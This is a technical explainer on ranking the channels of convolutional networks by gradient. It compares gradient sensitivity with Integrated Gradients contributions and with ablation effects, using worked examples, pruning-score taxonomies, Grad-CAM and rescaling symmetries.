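# Ranking the channels of a convolutional network by gradient, and how far the ranking measures influence

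## Channels, gradients and what influence can mean

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly on images, that passes a grid of pixels through a series of layers to reach a decision. The layers compute hundreds or thousands of intermediate maps of the image, and people who want to know how the network reached a decision often start by asking which maps mattered. One popular method ranks the maps by gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the values in a map change slightly. The method takes little computation and doesn't require changing the network. Whether it ranks the maps by influence depends on what "influence" means, because the word can refer to at least three quantities that can easily differ.

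### From pixels to a class score

A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights learned in training. The layer slides each filter over its input and, at every position, multiplies the filter's weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, with three values per pixel for red, green and blue. A filter of size 5 × 5 × 3 combines 75 values at each position. It fits into the image at 28 × 28 positions, so it produces a map of 28 × 28 numbers, and six such filters produce six maps. Filters in the next layer span all six maps, so they have size 5 × 5 × 6. Filters in later layers likewise span all the maps from the layer before.

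The map that one filter produces is its feature map. A channel, as the word is used here, is one filter together with its feature map, so the layer above has six channels. Most networks then apply the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. An activation is the value of a channel at one position, for one image, after that step. For channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$,

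$$a_k(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{c,u,v}F_k(c,u,v)\,x_c(i+u,\,j+v)\Big),$$

where $F_k$ is the filter, $b_k$ its bias and $x_c$ the $c$-th channel of the layer's input. Filters in the first layer often pick out oriented edges or opposing colours, according to Li and colleagues, while deeper ones tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

The last layer produces one number per class, the logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits $y_1, y_2, \dots$ into probabilities that sum to one:

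$$p_c=\frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_m e^{y_m}}.$$

Anyone who takes a gradient has to choose between the logit and the probability as the output, and the choice can change the result. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits to generate images typical of a class, because an optimiser can raise a probability merely by lowering the scores of the other classes. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) traces the difference to the derivative of the softmax. For any activation $a$,

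$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial a}=p_c\Big(\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a}-\sum_m p_m\frac{\partial y_m}{\partial a}\Big).$$

If an activation raises every logit by the same amount, the bracket is zero, so the gradient of the probability with respect to that activation is zero even when the gradient of the logit is large. Below, $y$ is the logit of one chosen class unless stated otherwise.

### One backward pass

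The gradient of $y$ with respect to a channel consists of the derivatives $\partial y/\partial a_k(i,j)$, one for each position. Each derivative is the rate at which $y$ changes when that single activation changes slightly, the other activations in the same layer stay fixed, and all the later layers respond.

A single backward pass gives the derivative of the chosen logit with respect to every activation in the network, so nobody has to nudge the activations one by one. First, the network processes the image in a forward pass, and the software stores the intermediate values. The backward pass then starts at the logit, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and moves back through the layers, multiplying by the local derivative of each operation. Simonyan and colleagues give the rules. At a convolution, the software convolves the incoming derivatives with the flipped filter. A ReLU passes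 the derivative back where its input was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, sends the derivative back to the position that held that value. The result at each layer has the same shape as that layer's activations.

Computing the gradient takes much less computation than removing channels one at a time. The network that Simonyan and colleagues trained has five convolutional layers, one with 64 filters and four with 256, for a total of 1,088 channels. Removing each channel in turn and rerunning the network would take 1,088 additional forward passes per image, while the gradient takes one backward pass.

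### Three quantities under one word

Researchers use "influence" in different senses, often without saying which they mean. The slides by Li and colleagues explain the gradient of the training loss $L$ with the question "how much does it influence L?". Simonyan and colleagues set out to rank pixels by their influence on a class score, then rank them by the size of the gradient. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, groups gradients under sensitivity analysis with occlusion, which covers a patch of the image and measures how far the score falls. But changing a channel slightly and removing it completely are different interventions, and a channel can rank high on one and low on the other.

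**Sensitivity** is how fast the output changes for a very small change in an activation:

$$s_k(i,j)=\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_k(i,j)}.$$

The gradient-magnitude score adds up the absolute values of these derivatives over all positions to get one number per channel.

**Contribution** is the part of the output credited to a channel, relative to a baseline, a reference set of activations $a^0$ (often all zeros). The usual demand is completeness, which says that the contributions of all channels in a layer must add up to the change in output between the baseline and the actual image:

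$$\sum_k C_k=y(a)-y(a^0).$$

Many different sets of numbers meet that demand. A common way to pick one is Integrated Gradients, a method that moves all activations together in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values and accumulates the gradient on the way:

$$C_k=\sum_{i,j}\big(a_k(i,j)-a^0_k(i,j)\big)\int_0^1\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_k(i,j)}\bigg|_{a^0+\alpha(a-a^0)}d\alpha.$$

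As Bau explains, this is an ordinary line integral cut into pieces, which is why the pieces add up.

**Ablation effect** is the change in the output when someone replaces the whole channel by a fixed value $r_k$, such as zero or the channel's mean:

$$E_k=y(a)-y(a\text{ with }a_k\text{ replaced by }r_k).$$

A positive $E_k$ means that the channel was holding the logit up.

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for geoscience, distinguishes sensitivity, which is measured in units of output per unit of input, from contribution, which is measured in units of output. Its example is $y=\sin x_1+\cos x_2$ at the point $(0,0)$, where $y=1$. The derivative is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, but $x_2$ makes the whole contribution, since $\sin 0=0$ and $\cos 0=1$. These contributions assume a baseline at which both terms are zero, such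 as $(0,\pi/2)$. If the baseline is $(0,0)$ instead, neither variable contributes anything, so a contribution has a definite value only relative to a stated baseline.

Activation strength, a fourth candidate, is a poor measure of influence. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) computed contributions for the channels of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, over the 50,000 validation images of the ImageNet dataset. The contributions were calculated with Integrated Gradients for the highest logit and summed over positions. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, but the contributions took both signs, so a strongly active channel could be lowering the logit. The contributions were also concentrated in fewer channels than the activations were. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations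 via hierarchical testing* (2026) likewise distinguishes activations, which characterise what a unit detects in the input, from relevance scores (a kind of contribution), which also reflect how the later network uses the unit for each class.

### The linear case, and what changes after it

Suppose a model has a single channel with one position, whose activation is $a$, and the output is $y=wa$. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $w$. The channel's contribution relative to zero is $wa$, and setting the channel to zero lowers the output by the same amount. Even in this simple model, the gradient differs from the other two measures by a factor of $a$.

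Ranking inputs by gradient can give the opposite order to ranking them by contribution. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) imagine two investments that grow into a capital of $C=1.05x_1+10x_2$ after ten years. Someone puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second and ends up with 115,000. The gradient is almost ten times larger for the second investment, but the first supplied 105,000 dollars of the final sum and the second only 10,000. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient shows where the next dollar should go and the contribution shows where the money came from. Ancona and colleagues write that the two tasks "only converge when the model is linear", but the model in their example is linear and the rankings still differ. They do prove that the contribution methods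 they study all agree with the effect of setting inputs to zero, for every subset of inputs, if and only if the model behaves linearly.

Simonyan and colleagues also start from a linear model, and they treat it as obvious that the size of the weights defines the importance of the pixels. This is defensible because all pixels share one scale, but nothing guarantees that two channels do.

Many real networks end in a linear step. ResNet-50 averages each channel of its last convolutional layer over the $N$ positions and feeds the averages $\bar a_k$ to a linear classifier, so $y=b+\sum_k w_k\bar a_k$. The derivative at every position is $w_k/N$, and the gradient-magnitude score is $|w_k|$. For a given class, that score is the same for every image, including a blank one, whereas the contribution $w_k\bar a_k$ changes with the image.

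In a linear model with a zero baseline, all three measures rank the channels by size in the same order if every channel has the same non-zero activation, or if the activations differ too little to change the order of the weights. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) describes a network that comes close to this. Its last hidden units take only the values 0 and 1 and feed a linear classifier, and the paper scores each unit by the absolute value of its weight. When a unit is on, its weight equals its weight times its activation. A unit that is off keeps its place in the ranking by weight, although it adds nothing for that image and removing it would change nothing.

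In nonlinear models, contribution and ablation effect can also differ. An identity from Ancona and colleagues shows why. The effect of setting one feature to zero equals its value times the average derivative as that feature alone moves between zero and its actual value. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline also multiplies the value by an average derivative, but takes the average while all features move together. The plain gradient is the derivative at the actual activations, where both paths end. The choice of path makes no difference if the derivative is constant, but a single ReLU in a later layer is enough to make it matter. Suppose three channels, each with one position, have activations 4, 2 and 2.5, and the output is $y=\max(0,\,a_1+a_2-3)+a_3=5.5$.

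| Channel | Activation | Sensitivity | Contribution (Integrated Gradients from zero) | Ablation effect (set to zero) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sum | | | 5.5 | 7.5 |

Sensitivity ranks the three channels equally, contribution puts channel 3 first, and ablation puts channel 1 first. Channels 1 and 2 add nothing until their sum exceeds 3, so removing either one also reduces what the other adds, and the ablation effects add up to more than the whole output. No better formula will fix this because, as Ancona and colleagues observe, one number per feature is not enough to describe how features interact.

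### Why people rank channels

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) concede in their technical review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, that the definition of importance "lacks rigorous mathematical support". An explanation assigns many scores to account for one prediction, so infinitely many sets of scores fit. A score can be judged only against a specific question, and the choice of question depends on what the ranking is for.

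To explain one prediction, people usually need contributions, which measure how much of a logit came through a channel, compared with a baseline. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) similarly defines the importance of a hidden unit as the flow of attribution through it, for a single input or over a set of inputs. To find out whether the prediction would have stayed the same without the channel, they need the ablation effect instead. To find the smallest change that would alter the output, they need sensitivity. Ancona and colleagues give adversarial perturbations (tiny edits to an image that make a network misclassify it) as the practical case.

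Finding the units a class depends on requires ablation over many images. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) removes single units and matches each to the class whose accuracy falls most. Melander and colleagues removed groups of channels chosen by their patterns of contribution. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left accuracy on other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could accurately classify only the target class. These experiments measure accuracy rather than a logit, which matters for any comparison with a gradient, because a removal can lower the correct class's logit on every image without reducing accuracy, as long as that logit stays the highest.

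Pruning, the removal of channels to make a network smaller and faster, also depends on the ablation effect, measured as the change in loss or accuracy over a whole dataset. A channel's contribution to the correct logit can be misleading here, because a channel that only lowers the logits of wrong classes contributes nothing to the correct one, yet removing it can still cause errors. Pruning also removes many channels at once, and as the table shows, the effects of removing channels individually need not add up to the effect of removing them together.

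## How gradients become a ranking of channels

Whatever a ranking is for, programs compute it in much the same way. A backward pass gives each channel a whole map of derivatives, with one derivative per position and a new map for every image, but a ranking needs a single number per channel. Getting from the maps to the ranking takes seven steps:

1. Choose the output to differentiate, such as the logit of one class, the difference between two logits, a probability or the training loss.
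2. Run the image forward through the network.
3. Run backward from the chosen output to get the derivative at every position of every channel.
4. Reduce each channel's map of derivatives to one number, for example by adding up the absolute values.
5. Scale the numbers, if the ranking covers several layers.
6. Repeat this for more images and average, if the ranking should hold for a class or a dataset.
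7. Sort the channels by score.

If step 4 adds up absolute values and step 5 does nothing, the score of channel $k$ over $M$ images is

$$G_k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial y^{(m)}}{\partial a^{(m)}_k(i,j)}\right|,$$

where the superscript marks the image. For a single image this is the plain gradient-magnitude score.

### Four choices behind every score

Researchers who prune networks have published many channel scores, usually as one component of a larger algorithm, which makes the scores hard to compare. Persand, Anderson and Gregg (2019), in *A Taxonomy of Channel Pruning Signals in CNNs*, split each score into four parts. The base input $X$ is the set of numbers the score starts from. The pointwise metric $f$ gives each of those numbers a value, the reduction $R$ combines the values into one, and the scaling $K$ divides the result:

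$$S=\frac{1}{K}\,R\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_N)\big).$$

| Part | Options in the scheme | In the gradient-magnitude score |
|---|---|---|
| Base input | The filter's weights, or its activations | Activations |
| Pointwise metric | The number itself, its gradient, the two multiplied, terms with second derivatives, or 1 if the number is positive and 0 if not | Gradient |
| Reduction | Signed sum, sum of absolute values, absolute value of the sum, sum of squares, square of the sum, root of summed squares | Sum of absolute values |
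| Scaling | None, the number of values, the size of all scores in the layer, the number of weights removed | None |

The parts are mostly independent, so anyone can mix them, and Persand and colleagues built 396 scores that way.

The choice of base input matters more for gradients than it may seem. Weights and activations both make sense for whole channels, because zeroing everything that feeds a feature map leaves the map empty. Persand (2022), in *Improving Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning of Convolutional Neural Networks*, works through an example that adds up the absolute gradients of a filter's weights. But a filter applies the same weight at every position, so the derivative for one weight is already a sum over positions:

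$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial F_k(c,u,v)}=\sum_{(i,j):\,a_k(i,j)>0}\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_k(i,j)}\;x_c(i+u,\,j+v).$$

The absolute value is taken after that sum, so positive and negative terms can cancel. The sum also leaves out positions where the ReLU outputs zero, but the score based on activations still counts them. The two scores can therefore rank the same filters differently.

None of the published pruning scores in Persand's tables combines activations, plain gradients and absolute values. The closest is a score by Liu and Wu that averages a channel's gradients over positions. The thesis writes it as a signed average, while Persand, Anderson and Gregg (2020), in *Composition of Saliency Metrics for Pruning with a Myopic Oracle*, write it with an absolute value around the sum. The difference is serious for pruning, because a program that removes the channels with the lowest signed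 scores would start with those whose gradients are most negative. These are gradients of the loss, so raising the activations of those channels would lower the loss fastest.

The 2020 paper also estimates that, if a backward pass takes about as long as a forward pass, computing gradient scores for the whole network takes as long as testing the removal of two channels on the same images.

### Which output to differentiate

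Pruning scores usually start from the loss, since the aim is to keep the loss low. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, $L=-\log p_c$ for the correct class $c$, and the derivative of the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=\sum_m p_m\frac{\partial y_m}{\partial a}-\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a}.$$

As $p_c$ approaches 1, the sum approaches $\partial y_c/\partial a$ and the right-hand side approaches zero. A channel can therefore have a large gradient for the logit and almost none for the loss when the network is confident and correct. When a loss-based score is averaged over many images, those with low $p_c$ tend to dominate it. Such scores can still be useful. Persand and colleagues found that gradients of exactly zero are rare in practice, even though some pruning methods assume that training has reduced the gradients to zero.

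To study why the network chose class $c$ over class $m$, one can rank channels by the gradient of the logit difference $y_c-y_m$. A channel that raises the "cat" and "dog" logits at the same rate may rank high for either logit alone, but it scores zero for their difference.

Any other output can be used if it is a single number that the software can differentiate. Melander and colleagues tried the highest logit, the sum of the top few logits and the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how uncertain the network is. For all three, contributions were concentrated in fewer positions than activations were, though this doesn't show whether the channels kept their order.

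Some networks have no classes. *REACH* (Ngorima, Helberg and Davel, 2026) studies one that estimates how a radio signal changes on its way between vehicles. The paper differentiates the sum of the network's squared outputs, which doesn't require the true answer. But a filter can score high by affecting the size of the estimate, whether or not it makes the estimate more accurate.

### From a map of derivatives to one number

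The most common reductions can disagree completely. Suppose three channels, P, Q and R, have the following derivatives at four positions:

| Channel | Derivatives | Signed sum | Mean | Sum of absolute values | Root of summed squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 1.25 | 5 | 5 |
| Q | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |
| R | 2, −2, 2, −2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

Q comes first by signed sum, R by absolute sum and P by the root of summed squares. The mean is the signed sum divided by the number of positions, so it gives the same order here.

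Each reduction corresponds to a different small change in the channel. The signed sum is the rate at which the output changes when every activation in the channel rises by the same amount. The absolute sum is the largest change in the output, per unit of $\varepsilon$, when each activation may move by up to a tiny $\varepsilon$ in either direction. In R, this largest change comes from raising the activations at two positions and lowering them at the other two. The root of summed squares is the largest change in the output, again per unit of $\varepsilon$, when $\varepsilon$ instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to the channel. This measure favours a channel like P, whose influence is concentrated in one place. Removing the channel is unlike any of these small changes because it moves each activation by its full value.

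Positive and negative derivatives in the same map can cancel in a signed sum. Persand and colleagues found that, across the pointwise metrics they tried, raw signed sums gave rankings that poorly reflected the effect of pruning, and they advise against using such sums. Of the other reductions, sums of squares did slightly better on average, but none was consistently bad.

Yet the best-known channel weight is a signed one. Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, produces a heatmap of the image regions that support a class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the gradient of the class's logit with respect to the feature maps of a convolutional layer, usually the last one, and average it over the $N$ positions of each channel:

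$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_k(i,j)}.$$

They then multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the maps and apply a ReLU to keep only the positive part:

$$H(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_k\,a_k(i,j)\Big).$$

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the method in this form and describes $\alpha_k$ as one importance weight per channel. Selvaraju and colleagues call these numbers "neuron importance weights". The name can mislead, because the heatmap depends on both the weight and the activation. Sorting channels by $\alpha_k$ alone ignores the activations, so a channel can rank high even if its feature map is empty and adds nothing to the heatmap.

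Grad-CAM uses the sign of $\alpha_k$ as well as its size. If $\alpha_k$ is negative, raising the whole channel lowers the logit, so the channel counts against the class wherever it is active. Selvaraju and colleagues also negate every gradient to highlight regions that would make the network change its decision. This reverses the ranking by $\alpha_k$ but leaves a ranking by absolute values unchanged, so the gradient-magnitude score can't separate channels that support a class from channels that oppose it.

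They tested the heatmaps. For example, they compared the maps with the effect of covering patches of the image and found an average rank correlation of 0.254 over 2,510 images, against 0.168 to 0.220 for three existing methods. This is evidence about which regions of the image matter, and only indirect evidence about which channels matter.

$\alpha_k$ is a partial linearisation of the later layers, meaning that it treats their output as changing in proportion to changes in their input. The approximation is exact for the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, because only linear steps follow it. Elsewhere, it may hold only for tiny changes. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) therefore computes two numbers per channel, one for the strength of the gradient and one for how quickly the gradient changes around the current activations. Channels whose gradient changes relatively slowly keep more of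 their influence on the final heatmap.

### Comparing layers and averaging images

Scaling usually doesn't change the ranking within a layer, because all the layer's feature maps have the same number of positions and so are divided by the same number. Between layers, it can change the ranking a great deal. A 56 × 56 map has 64 times as many derivatives to add up as a 7 × 7 map, and taking the mean removes that advantage. It isn't obvious that the advantage should be removed, though, because a larger map has more places where a change could affect the output.

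Another option is to divide each score by the root of the summed squares of all scores in its layer. Persand notes that this helps when scores differ drastically in magnitude between layers. It can also promote the wrong channels. Suppose one layer has two channels, with scores of 0.02 and 0.01, and another has three channels that each score 20. After scaling, the channel with 0.02 gets 0.89 and each of the channels with 20 gets 0.58. If the first layer's scores were small because that layer hardly affects the output, scaling removes that information.

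Some pruning methods divide each channel's score by the number of weights that would be removed with the channel. This favours removing large channels, which makes sense for saving memory but is irrelevant to explaining a prediction.

Signs matter again when averaging over images. Persand gives the usual order, which is to compute a complete score for each image and then average the scores. Averaging the derivatives first and taking absolute values afterwards lets derivatives of opposite sign cancel. If a derivative is +1 on half the images and −1 on the other half, the usual order gives 1 and the reverse order gives 0.

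Taking the square root of each channel's score after averaging over images doesn't change the ranking, as Persand points out, but taking it for each image before averaging can. For example, one channel might have a root of summed squares of 3 on each of two images, while another has 5 on one image and 0 on the other. The first channel ranks higher if we average the roots (3 against 2.5), but the second ranks higher if we average the sums of squares (9 against 12.5).

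*Air Quality Downscaling with Station-Guided Pseudo-Supervision* (2026) ranks the input channels of an air-quality model by the absolute gradient of the loss, averaged over positions and validation samples. Each channel's score is given as a percentage of the total. According to the paper, this score, unlike removing or shuffling a channel, does not directly measure the channel's effect on the model's error.

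Ngorima and colleagues score the 1,280 filters of their radio network by the absolute gradient multiplied by the absolute activation, averaged over positions. They also average over 500 transmissions, because noise dominates the scores from a single one. The rankings were almost the same under six radio conditions, with a mean rank correlation of 0.96. They label 232 filters redundant because these scored low under all six. They made smaller networks by training narrower ones from scratch, which can show that fewer filters are enough but not that the low-ranked filters were the right ones to drop.

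### An early test on faces

Lo, Cohen and Ding (2015), in *Prediction Gradients for Feature Extraction and Analysis from Convolutional Neural Networks*, did remove the channels they had ranked. They wanted a number for how much each channel matters to the recognition of a particular person, and they built it in three stages. The prediction gradient is the derivative of the network's output for the correct person with respect to one activation. The class gradient averages this over all images of that person. The convolutional gradient combines all positions of a feature map with a Frobenius norm, which here is just the root of summed squares. In the order in which the paper defines these quantities, the score of channel $k$ for person $t$ is

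$$\delta_k^{(t)}=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\Big(\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{n\in X_t}\frac{\partial y_t^{(n)}}{\partial a_k^{(n)}(i,j)}\Big)^2},$$

where $X_t$ is the set of images of that person. The averaging comes first, so derivatives from different photographs can cancel. Lo and colleagues acknowledge that averaging would be meaningless if the gradients varied too much between images of the same person. They looked at three photographs each of three people and found that much the same channels had the highest gradients each time.

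Lo and colleagues deliberately used a small network. It had three convolutional layers with 5, 8 and 10 channels, 23 in all, followed by a hidden layer of 20 units. It used the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a smooth function with values between −1 and 1, instead of the ReLU. They trained it for 250 passes over 75% of the images in the Yale face database, which has 15 people photographed under 11 conditions. The trained network had an error rate of 4.88%.

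The scores varied widely between people. The strongest channel for person 15 scored 0.252, and the strongest for person 14 scored 0.002. If the outputs were softmax probabilities, which the paper doesn't specify, the gap could simply reflect a difference in the network's confidence about the two people. The order of the channels was more consistent. The same two channels in the third layer ranked last for all five people whose rankings the paper lists, and one channel in the first layer ranked first or second for four of them.

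For each of these five people, Lo and colleagues set the strongest channel to zero, then the two strongest, and so on up to the ten strongest. They did the same with the weakest channels, up to twenty. At each stage they measured the error on that person's photographs and on everyone's.

Removing three or more of the strongest channels did substantial damage. The network failed on person 12 after losing four channels and on person 10 after losing eight. Removing the ten strongest brought errors close to 100%, whichever person's ranking was used. Removing the ten weakest left the overall error below 25%, and for many of the rankings it stayed below 50% even after the fifteen weakest were removed. The ranking clearly contained some information about which channels the network needed.

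The ranking was less reliable for individual people. Removing the seven weakest channels sharply raised the error on person 12, but removing two more lowered it again. When Lo and colleagues removed the strongest channels for person 7, the network began to misidentify other people before it stopped recognizing person 7. Since the rankings for different people overlapped so much, they may have picked out channels that mattered more for recognizing faces in general than for recognizing any particular person.

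The experiment also doesn't compare the results with removing channels at random. Ten channels are 43% of this network, so removing ten at random might have done a lot of damage too. Lo and colleagues didn't try ranking channels by activation either. They observe that three channels hardly seem to respond in pictures of the feature maps, and all three have low gradients. A simpler measure of how much a channel responds might have found the same ones.

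The tests used the entire database, including the training photographs, so they partly measured the damaged network's memory of faces it was trained on. Success in a tiny tanh network is also weak evidence about large ReLU networks, because tanh keeps every activation within the same narrow range, while ReLU activations have no upper limit and can differ far more in scale from one channel to the next.

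### A ranking that goes wrong

A small constructed example shows how badly the gradient-magnitude score can fail even when the calculation is correct. Take four channels, A to D, with four positions each, and let the logit be

$$y=0.5\sum_i A_i+3\sum_i B_i+3\min\Big(\sum_i C_i,\,1\Big)+2\,(D_1-D_2+D_3-D_4).$$

For this image, every activation is 2 in A, 0 in B, and 1 in C and D. The four terms are 4, 0, 3 and 0, so the logit is 7.

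| Channel | Derivatives | Sum of absolute values | Root of summed squares | Signed sum | Drop in $y$ when the channel is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 2, −2, 2, −2 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient-magnitude score ranks the channels B, D, A, C. Removing either of the top two changes nothing, because B is already zero and the effects of D's four positions cancel. C scores zero because its sum is well past the limit of 1, so a slight change has no effect. Removing the whole channel, however, loses 3 of the 7 points.

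Other ways of reducing each channel's gradients to a single score don't fix the ranking. The square root of the summed squares gives the same order, and the signed sum lowers D but leaves B first. Grad-CAM's weight, the mean gradient, also puts B first, although B would add nothing to the heatmap. Removing the two channels with the highest gradient-magnitude scores at once would leave the logit at 7, while removing the two with the lowest would reduce it to 0.

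## Large gradients on inactive or rescaled channels

Channel B ranked first in the four-channel example, although it was zero everywhere, because the gradient-magnitude score measures only the effect of a small step. Ranking channels by this score assumes that steps of equal size are comparable across channels. Suppose that, over many images, one channel's activations range from 0 to 0.1 and another's from 0 to 50. A step of 0.05 covers half the range of the first channel and a thousandth of the range of the second, but the gradient does not account for this difference.

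### Channels that are off

A channel that is zero at every position has an ablation effect of zero, but its gradient comes from the layers after it. Let $G_m$ be the $m$-th filter of the next layer and $z_m$ the values that this filter produces before the ReLU. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_k(i,j)}=\sum_m\sum_{u,v}G_m(k,u,v)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_m(i-u,\,j-v)}.$$

The activation $a_k(i,j)$ isn't a factor on the right-hand side, so an inactive channel with large outgoing weights can outrank every active channel in its layer.

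Taking the gradient before the ReLU instead of after it would give B a score of zero, because the ReLU's derivative is zero wherever its input is negative. But this only corrects the scores of channels that are zero everywhere. A channel with an activation of 0.001 everywhere keeps its full gradient, though removing it would usually change very little.

The gradient of an inactive channel still helps predict what the channel would do if it fired. If a network fails to recognise a dog whose ears are hidden, a large positive gradient on an inactive ear channel suggests that visible ears would have raised the "dog" logit. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, this prediction is exact for any amount of firing, but in earlier layers it may hold only for weak firing.

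However, the gradient describes the effect of editing the activation directly, not of editing the image. If the filter's output before the ReLU is −5, a slight change to the pixels leaves the channel at zero. The gradient also doesn't show how strongly the channel fires on other images, or whether it ever fires. A channel that is off for every image in a dataset can have a large average gradient, but zeroing it wouldn't change any predictions on that dataset.

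### Rescaling a channel without changing the network

Active channels can be misranked too, because a ReLU network doesn't fix the units in which it measures a channel. Choose any $c>0$, multiply the incoming weights and bias of channel $k$ by $c$, and divide its outgoing weights by $c$:

$$F'_k=cF_k,\qquad b'_k=cb_k,\qquad G'_m(k,u,v)=\frac{G_m(k,u,v)}{c}.$$

The filter's output before the ReLU grows by a factor of $c$. Since $\max(0,cz)=c\max(0,z)$ for positive $c$, the activation also grows by $c$. The next layer multiplies this larger activation by smaller weights,

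$$G'_m(k,u,v)\,a'_k(i+u,\,j+v)=\frac{G_m(k,u,v)}{c}\;c\,a_k(i+u,\,j+v)=G_m(k,u,v)\,a_k(i+u,\,j+v),$$

so every $z_m$ stays the same, and so does every later activation and every prediction, for every image. The derivatives $\partial y/\partial z_m$ stay the same too. The only thing that changes in the chain rule above is $G_m$, which is now smaller by a factor of $c$:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a'_k(i,j)}=\frac{1}{c}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_k(i,j)}.$$

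*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that this rescaling leaves the function of a fully connected network unchanged, and *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines this symmetry for every hidden neuron in a ReLU network. In a convolutional network, all positions of a channel share one filter, so they also share one $c$.

For example, suppose two channels have one position each, with activations $a_1=0.5$ and $a_2=4$, and the logit is $y=6a_1+2a_2=11$. The gradients are 6 and 2, so channel 1 ranks first. Rescaling channel 1 with $c=6$ changes its activation to 3 and its outgoing weight to 1, and the logit is still $3+8=11$. The gradients are now 1 and 2, so channel 2 ranks first.

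Rescaling can put channels with non-zero scores in any order. Setting $c=G_k/S$ turns a non-zero score $G_k$ into any chosen positive score $S$. This doesn't affect the gradients of other channels, so a whole layer can be rescaled at once. Averaging over images doesn't prevent the reordering, because $c$ is the same for every image. Dividing by the size of all scores in the layer doesn't prevent it either, because each channel can have its own $c$. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on pairs of weight matrices. With scaling factors between 0.159 and 4.53, the gradient scores matched chosen targets to within about one part in a million. No prediction changed, and the logits differed by less than 0.00001.

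Engineers rescale trained networks for reasons other than ranking their channels. Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, wanted to store the weights of MobileNetV2, an image classifier for phones, as 8-bit integers. This worked badly because the weights of some channels covered a much wider range than those of others. They rescaled the channels so that each one's incoming and outgoing weights had equal ranges. Rescaling left accuracy on ImageNet at 71.70% at full precision and raised it from 0.11% to 69.91% at 8 bits.

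They didn't compute gradient scores, but their formula shows how much such scores could change. In their example, one channel has weights from −128 to 128 and another has weights from −0.5 to 0.5. If the outgoing weights of both channels have the same range, the rescaling raises the first channel's gradient 16-fold relative to the second's. Ranking the channels before and after this routine step could therefore give two different orders, even though the classifier is the same apart from rounding.

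Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, tested how rescaling affects a different score, the variance of a unit's activation, in a small convolutional network with 256 units before its final layer. Asiaee multiplied each unit's activation by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, divided its outgoing weights by the same factor, and kept the half of the units with the highest variance. The sets kept before and after rescaling overlapped by 0.346 (the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either), compared with 0.333 for random choices. Asiaee didn't test gradients, but the gradient of a logit with respect to a unit in that layer is the unit's outgoing weight to that logit, so the random factors would scramble a gradient ranking too.

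Gradients with respect to pixels don't have this problem. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) proposes that an attribution method should give the same results for any two networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs. Pixel gradients meet this requirement because they depend only on the function from images to outputs, and the image format fixes the units of a pixel. That function doesn't fix the units of a hidden channel. Training settles on some scale, but the same paper points out that it may reach different weights for the same function, depending for instance on the initial weights.

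### Batch normalisation and residual connections

*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) states the symmetry for networks without normalisation layers in which every connection has its own weight. Most modern image classifiers share weights between connections and use normalisation layers. They can still be rescaled, but the scaling factors go in different places.

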